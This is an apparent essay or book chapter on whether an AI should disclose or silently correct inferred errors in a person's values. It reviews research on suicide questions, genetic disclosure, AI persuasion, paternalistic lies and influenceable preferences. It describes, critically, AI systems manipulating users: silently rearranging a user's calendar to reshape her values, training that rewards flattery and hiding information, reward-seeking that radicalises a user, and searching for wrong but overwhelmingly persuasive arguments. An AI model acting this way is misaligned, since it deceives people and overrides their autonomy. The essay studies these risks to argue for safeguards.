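Some doctors worry that asking about suicide puts the idea into people's heads. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors in which 23% said they wouldn't assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for this reason. In an Australian survey, *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*, almost a third of adults shared the worry, and those who did were less likely to have asked a person at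 risk about suicide.

Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide. In the largest study, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 didn't. Two days later, the students who had answered the questions were slightly less distressed than the others.

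Some of the other papers are weaker evidence than they look. In one, people who had survived a suicide attempt were less likely to make another if someone telephoned them a month later. The callers offered support as well as asking questions, so the study doesn't show that the questions alone are harmless.

Later reviews compared people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't, and reached similar conclusions. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* (2022) pooled eight studies and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found some benefit. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises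 mental health research, this benefit was twice as large in adolescents as in adults.

But a study can fail to find harm because it is too small. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, summarises a primary-care trial in which 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other later said they had felt life wasn't worth living. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in suicidal thoughts, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Deaths by suicide are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so they are even harder to study. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that researchers can never rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after answering their questions. That is true, but failing to ask could also lead to a death.

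Averages can also hide people who react badly. For *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* (2023), Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues sent questions four times a day for three weeks to 82 people with suicidal thoughts. On average, their moods didn't change. Looking back, 69% described the experience as positive, but 22% said their mood had worsened and 18% said the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects.

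*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, an interview study of people at particularly high risk, found that questions could intensify or even trigger suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within a few hours, and nobody reported any influence on their plans or behaviour. The researchers had told participants to stop if the questions became too much, which may have helped.

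So if someone seems to be in danger, an AI should ask them directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and help them reach someone who can support them. It shouldn't ask repeatedly, and it should make it easy for them to stop. This doesn't make it safe to *tell* someone that their values favour their death. The people in these studies were asked how they felt, and nobody suggested that dying might be the right conclusion.

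### Predictive tests for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disease, and a genetic test can show that a healthy person will develop it. Before testing programmes began, many people feared that this news would lead to suicides.

Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide*, sent questionnaires to centres around the world that offered predictive testing for Huntington's disease. Of 4,527 people tested, 44 (0.97%) had what the researchers called a catastrophic event: 5 died by suicide, 21 attempted it and 18 were hospitalised for psychiatric reasons. The true number could be higher, because centres may not have heard about every event that happened after people left.

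All five people who died already had signs of Huntington's disease, which itself greatly increases the risk of suicide. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased*, estimate that in England the odds of dying by suicide are about nine times as high for people with the disease as for people without it. According to *Risk Factors and Interventions for Suicide in Huntington's Disease*, psychiatric symptoms often appear before movement problems, so some people may be depressed because of the disease before they get their result.

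The result did seem to matter for some people, though. Thirteen people without signs of the disease had a catastrophic event in the first year, and 11 of them had received bad news. The gene passes to about half of an affected parent's children, so if the result made no difference, you would expect about six or seven. Catastrophic events were also more common among people who were unemployed or had had psychiatric problems in the five years before the test.

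Another study, *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, helps separate the effect of knowing one carries the gene from the effect of the gene itself. It covers relatives of people with the disease, including some who carried the gene but had never sought a test. The table gives the relatives' average scores for behavioural symptoms on a scale from 0 to 176, where higher is worse.

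| | Carries the gene | Doesn't carry the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Had sought a test | 12.7 (248 people) | 7.8 (41 people) |
| Hadn't sought a test | 11.2 (112 people) | 6.5 (224 people) |

Carrying the gene makes a difference of almost 5 points in both rows. Having sought a test makes a difference of about 1.5 points, small enough to be chance given how much scores vary from person to person. That difference is also about as large for non-carriers, who got good news, so it may have more to do with what kind of person seeks a test than with the result.

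I wouldn't give the non-carriers too much weight, because only 41 of them had sought a test, and most people who get good news probably have little reason to join a study of Huntington's disease. More importantly, over half of these relatives (336 of 625) had never sought a test. Many of those who did presumably expected to cope with the answer. An AI that volunteers a finding prevents people from protecting themselves by not asking.

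### Genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease

The best evidence comes from the REVEAL trials, because the researchers chose at random who would learn their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. They tested for ε4, a version of the APOE gene that makes the disease more likely but not certain. In an early trial of 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's, the researchers told one group which version they had and didn't tell the other. The two groups had a similar mix of genes and family histories, so any difference between them would probably have come from being told.

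Anxiety and depression did not differ significantly over the following year. Roberts (2013), one of the investigators, reports that 59% of people called the impact of the information positive, 27% neutral and 14% negative. While 9% became more anxious about Alzheimer's, 38% became less anxious.

A later REVEAL trial involved 114 people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition that can develop into dementia, and gave some of them a risk estimate that took account of their APOE gene. The researchers decided in advance that they had to rule out increases of 3.3 points on an anxiety scale and 1 point on a depression scale. The largest increases compatible with their data were 2.3 and 0.5 points. This is considerably better evidence of safety than failing to find a significant difference.

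But telling people can be harmless on average and still leave a substantial minority feeling worse, at least for a while, because the effects of good and bad news can cancel out in the average. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* describes a study that followed 76 people after they learned which version of the APOE gene they had. Most of the 49 people without the risky version felt relieved, and none said they felt depressed a month later. Of the 27 people with it, 8 said they felt depressed after a month, and 4 still did after ten months.

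The trials also left out the people an AI should worry about most. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes that the studies excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression, that many participants were women or well educated, and that researchers followed them for only about a year. Green (2015) adds that the earlier trial gave people extended counselling. If Tom is depressed, a trial like this would have excluded him, and he would get the news from his calendar without any counselling.

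Telling people about something can also change it. The same review reports that learning an APOE result lowered people's opinion of their own memory and their scores on memory tests. The news didn't change the gene, so some of them probably did worse because they expected to. But people with the risky version were also more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, and they could hardly have planned for that risk without being told about it.

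### Suicide after a cancer diagnosis

The evidence on cancer diagnoses is much more worrying. According to *Suicide Risk Among Individuals Diagnosed With Cancer in the US, 2000-2016*, people were about seven times as likely as the general population to die by suicide in the first six months after diagnosis. The risk then fell, and five to nine years after diagnosis it was slightly below average. *Suicide after a Diagnosis of Cancer* (Michalek, Caetano dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) found a similar early peak in Poland.

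The absolute number of suicides after a cancer diagnosis is small. *Suicide risk following a new cancer diagnosis among Veterans* followed 240,410 American veterans, of whom 72 died by suicide in the first three months, an annual rate of 128.3 per 100,000, compared with 39.4 for veterans without cancer. Even if the diagnosis caused the whole difference, it would account for about 22 extra deaths per 100,000 people diagnosed in those three months. Henson, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of Suicide After Cancer Diagnosis in England*, studied 4.7 million patients and found that their risk over the whole study period was 20% higher than the general population's, or about 2 extra deaths per 100,000 people per year.

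The early peak suggests that the news itself causes some of the harm. If people were reacting only to their illness, you would expect the risk to be highest when the illness is worst, which for many cancers is not in the first few months. But patients often get a diagnosis because their symptoms have become bad, and they may soon face surgery, pain and the loss of their job. People with the deadliest cancers also die early, which leaves a healthier group in the later figures.

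The risk also depends heavily on the type of cancer and whether it has spread. In the American figures for the whole period, people whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body had nearly twice the usual suicide risk, while people whose cancer hadn't spread had almost exactly the usual risk. For prostate and thyroid cancer, the risk was below average. So being told you have cancer doesn't seem to raise the risk by itself. The increase could come from hearing that you will probably die or from how ill you are, and these studies can't separate the two because the patients with the worst news are also the sickest.

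Unlike the volunteers for genetic tests, most cancer patients didn't choose to find out, beyond agreeing to see a doctor about a symptom. Their reactions are therefore a better guide to what might happen when news arrives uninvited. But we can't learn much from them about whether silence would be safer, because a patient who doesn't know about their cancer can't consent to treatment and will usually find out anyway as it gets worse. Their experience is more useful for showing that people need support most in the first weeks and months after hearing bad news.

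### Who wants to know

If harm depends partly on whether people chose to find out, it matters how many would choose to. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reports home interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. In Germany, 87.7% would not want to know when they would die, and 89.5% would not want to know when their partner would die. Asked to imagine being newly married, 86.5% of the Germans would not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Only about 1% of people wanted the answer to every question.

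One explanation for why people choose not to know is regret. Suppose that learning you will die young would make your life worse by 50, learning you will die at an average age would change nothing, and learning you will live a long time would make your life better by 20. You could then regret asking by as much as 50, but regret not asking by at most 20. Someone who wants to avoid the largest possible regret therefore won't ask, even if a long life is much more likely than a short one.

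This is weaker support for silence than it looks, because the interviewers asked about fates that people mostly couldn't change. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero deliberately chose events that people seemed likely not to want to know about, and left out medical tests. They report that in earlier studies of tests for diseases and infections, typically only 10% to 30% of people refused. People can often act on a test result, as they can on a suspicion that they overwork out of guilt.

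One of their questions seems to me closer to an error in values than the questions about death. You have bought a sapphire on holiday for 2,000 euros and can't return it. Would you pay 50 euros to find out whether it is real? In Germany, 48.6% said they wouldn't. Some may just have wanted to save the money, but others presumably preferred to go on enjoying the stone. Maria might feel the same way about her thirty years of Saturdays at the shop, although she can still change what she does next Saturday.

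An AI can't easily guess who will want to know. People who didn't want to know when they would die nearly always didn't want to know the cause either, but people's answers about death were only weakly related to their answers about divorce. So an AI that knows Maria reads every medical result the day it arrives would learn little from that about whether she wants to hear a theory about her and her parents.

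People may also overestimate how bad knowing would be. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk* surveyed healthy adults, who expected to feel worried and sad on learning their genetic risk of Alzheimer's, even when the imagined result was low risk. The paper suggests that some of them may not have fully understood the scenario. Still, an AI that keeps quiet because it predicts someone would hate to know may be wrong, and it would do better to ask them.

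### News about one's own values

Nobody in these studies was told that something they valued was an error, but some of the findings should still apply. Almost all the reassuring evidence comes from people who had agreed to hear the news, had someone to prepare them for it, and weren't severely anxious or depressed at the time. An AI could copy those conditions by asking first, choosing a calm moment, and checking on the person over the following weeks. The medium may matter less. *CONNECT4 APOE* compared giving people their APOE results by telephone (301 people) and by video call (297 people), and found no significant differences in the main outcomes. Both groups could talk to a human being, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether software can take that person's place.

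The biggest difference is that a genetic test usually gets the gene right, while an AI's theory about someone's motives may well be wrong. A program in American veterans' hospitals comes closer to an AI's position. It uses a statistical model to flag the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated suicide risk, and a clinician then reviews their care and contacts them. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* reports that being flagged was associated with a 5% lower probability of a documented suicide attempt. But *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that only 0.05% of flagged patients, or 1 in 2,000, went on to die by suicide. Telling patients that a computer predicted they would kill themselves would have been cruel, and the prediction would have been false for nearly all of them. The clinicians could offer help without saying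 it, and an AI can do the same for Tom and leave its theory about his values until later.

People may also be more suggestible about their values than about their genes. If people can do worse on a memory test because of what they have heard about their DNA, Maria might start to feel guilty at the shop because an AI told her that she does. She would then sincerely confirm a claim that was false when the AI made it. Someone who gets bad news about their health can usually lean on the people and projects they care about, but Maria would be hearing that one of those is the problem. That could make the news harder to bear, or easier, since she can reject it.

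The worked example from the case for asking first can be used to estimate roughly how much harm would justify saying nothing. When the AI was 90% sure of the error and the person's answers were 95% reliable, asking scored 7.55 on average and leaving the matter alone scored 0. Suppose that hearing the suspicion hurts 14% of people, the share who called the impact negative in REVEAL. Leaving the matter alone would do better only if each of them lost more than about 54, which is over five times the gain from a successful correction. Ordinary disappointment is unlikely to be that bad. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 10,000 would also be enough, and none of the randomised trials was large enough to rule out a harm that rare. An AI should therefore be much more hesitant to offer a theory about someone's values if that person has a history of suicidal crises, but it should still ask as readily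 whether they are safe.

Researchers could test the rest fairly easily by recruiting people who want to hear what an AI has inferred about their values, randomly assigning them to hear it now or in three months, and comparing how the two groups feel in the meantime. They would need to analyse the people with unwelcome news separately, and to include some people whose values the AI has inferred wrongly.

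## Can informing someone be kept apart from persuading them?

Telling someone about an error in their values leaves the decision to them only if the explanation doesn't determine their choice. In an example on Arbital, a person choosing pizza toppings picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Yudkowsky warns that what they would ask for on learning that their preferences are circular might vary wildly with how the helper explains it.

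To become consistent, the person has to reverse one of the three choices, and the one they reverse determines which topping ranks first.

| Choice the explanation singles out as odd | Ranking after the person reverses it |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |

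When a person's three choices between pizza toppings are circular, a helper can truthfully single out any one of them as the one that doesn't fit, for example by saying "You took mushrooms over onions, which doesn't fit your other two choices." But each of the three possible statements steers the person towards a different pizza. Experimenters can produce circular preferences by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. An explanation also draws attention to some qualities over others.

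In the pizza case, the helper can show the person all three toppings and let them pick, but a fallback is harder to find for Maria. "You work Saturdays out of guilt towards your parents" and "You work Saturdays for your parents' sake" could describe the same evidence, and she might sincerely agree with whichever she heard.

The AI would then learn very little from her agreement. In the worked example about asking first, where the AI was 90% sure of an error, asking scored 7.55 because people rejected 95% of the mistaken corrections. If the AI's explanation is so persuasive that people reject only half of the mistaken corrections, the score falls to 3.05. If it persuades them to accept every correction, right or wrong, asking scores −1.5, which is worse than silent correction because the AI has also wasted their time.

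### Serving people whose preferences the AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an AI should aim for when its actions can change what a person wants. In most formal models, each person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the AI, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score a person in state θ gives the AI for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. Each action can change θ as well as the situation.

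Two versions of the same person can score the same action differently. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best according to every version of the person that the AI could bring about. Somebody then has to decide which version's scores count.

Carroll and colleagues also define an AI as influencing someone if the cognitive states that person is likely to go through differ from those they would have gone through if the AI had done nothing. This definition covers true statements that change someone's mind, as well as lies and flattery. Carroll and colleagues think that a change due only to new beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function. That would be a good way to separate informing from persuading, but they point out that current methods of learning preferences can't reliably distinguish beliefs, moods and values.

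In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob gives it a reward of 10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He then gives the AI 100 for showing him more and −100 for doing nothing. If the AI stops, he goes back to normal. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

| Whose scores count | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at any step |
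|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

In the second row, the AI loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. An AI that tries to please Bob as he goes along will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Most people would say the AI should listen to the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give exactly the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she feels energetic and wants it to keep nudging her, even at times when she is tired. An AI that looks only at the numbers has to treat Diana and Bob the same way.

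Maria doesn't want to hear the AI's theory about her guilt, but she may be glad once the AI has explained it. Her gratitude wouldn't show whether the AI had helped her understand herself better or had talked her into accepting its theory.

### Eight objectives and what is wrong with them

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have, and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement the AI serves | What it does to Bob and Diana | Main fault |
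|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changes both | It gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Changes both | Any change is fine if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Leaves both alone | It can lock people into their present errors |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Leaves both alone | It can't help them become any better than that |
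| The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they change | Leaves both alone | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Leaves both alone | It misses slow harms, such as those of clickbait |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version the AI could bring about | Leaves both alone | It may be able to do nothing at all |

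Except for choosing one version of a person's values as correct, every objective that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure that leaving her there is wrong, since nudging someone who has asked you not to is paternalistic. But teachers and therapists would be useless if they could never change anybody.

They count extrapolated volition among the objectives that choose a correct version of a person. Extrapolated volition could favour the original Bob and the energetic Diana, but only if its designers had already found a way to tell an improvement from a corruption. An AI can't use it to settle whether Maria's devotion is an error without already assuming the answer.

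An AI could try to respect Maria by serving her as she was at the start, judging its explanation by the values she had before she heard it. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this would respect her. First, a man using a therapy chatbot might start out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to serve his initial preferences would encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Second, serving someone's initial preferences doesn't always prevent change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will urge him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it.

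The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person does at least as well as they would if the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such a plan *unambiguously desirable*. The original Bob already gives the AI his top score for doing nothing, so showing him any conspiracy theory would make him worse off, and the AI may never do it. For the same reason, it may never nudge Diana.

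Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective avoids both kinds of failure, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent which desires someone hopes to have in the future. This may be the difference between Diana and Bob. Even while on the couch, Diana might hope to become someone who exercises, while Bob presumably doesn't hope to become a conspiracy theorist. An AI could find out by asking them before it tries to change anything.

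### How persuasive AI has become

An AI can become persuasive without its developers intending it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually rate a language model's answers after reading them. Training on those ratings can therefore reward anything that wins approval, including flattery, an air of authority and hiding information.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on how well AI persuades people. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers chose at random whether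 the persuader would be a human or an AI, and didn't tell participants which.

Talking to a random member of the public moved people 4.7 points towards the proposal, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. AI moved people about 13 points. Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching they moved people 9.7 points, still 4.1 fewer than the AI.

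Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to persuade people by giving them information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

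This suggests that an AI can't avoid persuading people by sticking to information, since information was how the AI persuaded them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

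Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 people in the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

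### Opinions, donations and values

These experiments don't show that AI can change people's values. Someone who wants less crime may drop a policy on hearing that it doesn't work, and still want less crime. Giving away a few more pence doesn't show that a person cares more about children. If the conversations had changed people's values, you might also expect more of the effect to last. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention research by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) on AI changing people's moral stance. A change in moral stance is closer to a change in values, but it could still come from a new belief about a particular case.

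It's unclear whether an AI would have more influence over Maria's values than over a stranger's opinion of a policy. She knows more about her own life than participants knew about most policies, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, though it was still 5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less. But Maria also trusts her assistant, which knows a great deal about her and could return to the subject every week. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

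An AI should also be careful with claims about values because people can't look them up. Maria could check a false claim about crime figures, but not a claim that love doesn't make people feel so tired on a Saturday.

### Arguments that work too well

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks an AI could corrupt people's values while trying to help them. He starts from adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. For example, someone can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that it looks unchanged to us, but a classifier calls it something else. Dai sees no reason to assume that human values lack similar weaknesses. Our judgement may work reasonably well in familiar situations and fail badly outside them. An AI that tries to discover what we want most could, in effect, be searching for inputs that make our judgement fail, and it might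 find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

An obedient AI could do this too. Suppose Maria asks whether her devotion to the shop is a mistake, and the AI considers a thousand possible answers and gives her the one she'll find most convincing. She then orders it to cut her hours. The AI has answered her question and followed her order, and it would stop at once if she told it to. But even if its argument was bad, she won't tell it to stop, because the argument convinced her.

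Dai adds that manipulation is easier to train than protection against it. A developer can easily measure whether a message changed someone's mind, but it's much harder to measure whether it did so for good reasons.

One main objection from other AI researchers is that people can reason explicitly, and can notice when a clever argument leads to a conclusion their instincts reject. Dai agrees that this helps, but thinks reasoning and instinct can be wrong in the same direction. He points out that cults have won people over without help from AI.

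The other objection is that a second AI could protect people by reading their messages first. If one AI can predict that a message will lead Maria to a conclusion she would later regret, an equally capable AI should be able to predict it too, and warn her. This seems right for threats and false statements, but Dai doubts it works for philosophical arguments, because the second AI may be no better than the first at telling a correct argument from a merely convincing one.

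Dai is arguing by analogy, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't test whether the analogy holds. But people in those experiments were poor at noticing false claims even when a web search could have exposed them, so it is hard to be confident that people would notice a bad argument about their own values.

### Ways to explain an error more fairly

An AI could guard against persuading people too strongly by being brief and slow. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly, although they were trying to find out why AI is so persuasive. If an AI told Maria its suspicion in fifty words and then waited, leaving her free to ask for more, it would probably have about as much influence over her as a very good debater. That is still a lot, but much less than the same AI would have if it sent her three hundred words at a time.

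The experiments provide only indirect evidence about other safeguards. Neutral wording probably isn't enough, because the AI already used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, and such differences in wording didn't account for its advantage. The choice of facts has to be neutral too. If the AI tells Maria about the Saturdays when she complained, it should also mention the ones when she stayed late only because she was enjoying herself. The pizza helper could list all three choices without calling any of them the odd one out.

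Another approach is to give several independent explanations and see whether the person's answer changes. If Maria gives the same answer after each one, that answer is more likely to be her own. But the first explanation will affect how she hears the second, and three explanations contain more claims than one, so together they may be more persuasive. They may also share a slant if the same AI writes them all. Using several AIs might not solve this, since pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others. Having one AI argue that Maria's devotion is guilt and another that it is love would help more.

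Giving people time to reflect looks promising, because so much of the AI's effect disappeared within months. But people may have forgotten what they heard, including the good reasons, and nobody in the experiments was using the time to make a decision. Reflection can also mislead. Dai lists it among our built-in safety mechanisms, but a commenter on his post thinks it is the dangerous part and that instinct keeps us safe, as when a grand theory of society implies that a class of people should be killed and we instinctively reject it. Maria should probably both take her time and notice how she feels at the shop.

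An outside adviser can help if the AI hasn't persuaded them too. Expertise may not protect them, since the debaters were less persuasive than the AI even after coaching, though being persuasive is a different skill from resisting persuasion. Maria would do better to describe the suspicion to an old friend in her own words and ask what the friend has noticed over the years. If she forwards the AI's message instead, the friend's opinion will be less independent.

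The AI could also disclose what it expects her to conclude, for example by saying, "I think you'll want to work less after reading this." She would then know which way the explanation is likely to push her. The prediction is also a useful check for the AI, because if it expects her to agree whether or not its theory is true, her agreement won't be evidence for the theory. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, but such a label discloses only who wrote the message. Trials of disclosed nudges are a closer comparison. The prediction might itself act as a suggestion, so it might be better to seal it and show it to her after she has decided.

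These safeguards require little technology, and an AI could combine most of them. They take time, so it makes sense to save the slower ones for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as selling the shop.

### Whether silence is any better

If telling people about an error also influences them, a defender of silent correction can argue that silence is no worse. Telling people and correcting silently both count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition. An AI that books Maria for fewer Saturdays without telling her may weaken her attachment to the shop over a year, just as an argument would.

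But when the AI argues with her, she knows it is trying to change her mind. She can answer back, ask a friend, or reject the argument later. The persuasion may also fade on its own, whereas a secretly rearranged calendar stays rearranged until someone notices. This advantage disappears if she does something irreversible while the argument is still fresh, which is a reason to slow that decision down rather than hide the argument.

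Influence also comes in degrees, so the lack of a perfectly neutral explanation doesn't make all explanations equally manipulative. A friend's remark over lunch and a month-long sales campaign can both change your mind, but people regard the campaign as worse. The same AI was far more persuasive at full speed than at human speed, so its designers can choose how persuasive to make it.

The argument for silence is stronger if the AI doesn't act on its finding. It then influences Maria less than it would by telling her, and Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective always permits doing nothing. But they acknowledge that doing nothing is hard to define in practice. Maria's assistant already plans her week, so if it carries on as before, it will keep booking the Saturdays that may be making her miserable. It can also mislead her by choosing what to leave out. If it mentions her guilt about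 the shop but never her guilt about neglecting her friends, it is pushing her in one direction, even if its wording is neutral.

An AI that can out-argue experts should never try to explain to someone that their values favour their own death. The explanation itself might persuade them, and their agreement would be extremely dangerous and worthless as evidence that the AI was right. Urging someone who may be suicidal to get help is also persuasion, but the AI doesn't need to be neutral about it, because the person will still be alive to correct the AI if it has misjudged the danger.

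## How people react to silent correction, and what current assistants do

Silent corrections don't always stay secret. Maria might compare this year's diary with last year's and notice that her Saturdays have changed. Whether she would mind is partly an empirical question, as is whether the correction would have worked if the AI had told her about it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one person interferes with another's choice.

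### Lies told for the hearer's own good

*A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018), a dissertation on well-meant lies, uses the example of Bob, who gives a poor presentation and asks his colleague Joe how it went. Joe could say it went badly, so that Bob can improve, or say it went well, to spare his feelings. If Joe lies without knowing which answer Bob would prefer, his lie is *paternalistic*, because it rests on an assumption about what is good for Bob. If both of them know that the lie leaves Bob better off, it is *unequivocally prosocial*. Real lies can fall anywhere between the two.

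*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018), which the dissertation reprints, reports seven studies, with 2,260 people, of how people react when they discover such lies. Five of the studies used a game. A "sender" sees the result of a computer's coin flip and tells the participant either "heads" or "tails". In most versions the participant then guesses how the coin landed. A right guess earns one reward and a wrong guess earns another, but only the sender knows what the rewards are. A sender who thinks the reward for a wrong guess is better can therefore lie to steer the participant towards it. The sender's own pay doesn't depend on the guess. (The sender was fictional, and the computer picked the message at random.) Afterwards the participants learned how the coin had landed and what both rewards were, and rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7.

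| Rewards the sender chose between | Rating if the sender told the truth | Rating if the sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of $1, or a 25% chance of $2.25 | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A ticket for a $25 McDonald's card, or for a $25 Whole Foods card | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| A ticket for $10 today, or for $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |
| One or two tickets for the same gamble | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| One or two tickets for the same sum | 4.50 | 4.70 |

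In the first three rows, people found the two rewards about equally attractive on average, so a lie could only reflect the sender's view of what was good for them. They rated these liars 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than truth-tellers. In the last two rows, the lie got them a second ticket, and they rated the liars slightly higher than truth-tellers, though chance could explain both differences. In the first study, they also rated the lie that got them a second ticket as less deceptive than the other kind (5.03 out of 7, against 6.05), although the false statement about the coin was the same.

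Moving Fred's diamond to the box he asked for is like getting him a second ticket, because he wants the diamond and would see the benefit at once. Booking Maria fewer Saturdays is more like choosing her gift card, because reasonable people disagree about how to spend a Saturday. Even if the AI is sure that she works out of guilt, that doesn't make the benefit obvious to her.

Lupoli reports three beliefs that helped explain the low ratings. People thought the paternalistic liar wasn't trying to do what was best for them, had violated their autonomy, and had misjudged what they wanted. The first belief would often have been unfair to a real sender. Of the 148 people who played that role in a pilot study, 44 lied, and on average they agreed that they had chosen the message they thought was best for the other person. Lupoli and colleagues found that liars who stated their good intentions undid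 only some of the damage.

The third belief is odd because the researchers had randomly varied which reward went with the lie, and people thought the liar had chosen wrongly in either case. To find out why, the researchers asked 223 people whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months, then had them play the game. Those who got their reward through an honest message rated their satisfaction with it at 5.49 out of 7, and those who got it through a lie rated it at 4.65. The lie reduced satisfaction by about the same amount whether or not people got the reward they preferred.

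This result is evidence against the hope that people won't mind silent correction once they see that the AI was right. It also shows that being right matters. People who got the reward they preferred were 1.37 points more satisfied than people who didn't, while honesty made a difference of only 0.84 points.

The stakes in these games were small and the liar was a stranger. Maria might forgive an assistant that had helped her for years, or she might feel more betrayed. An AI can rearrange her diary without saying anything false, and the games didn't test how people feel about silence. But people objected mainly to someone else assuming what was good for them, and silently correcting a person's values depends on the same kind of assumption.

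### Whether a correction has to be secret to work

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that defaults, the options that take effect unless you choose something else, "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling Maria that the AI has started leaving her Saturdays free might make her fill them again, so an AI trying to keep them free would have a reason not to tell her.

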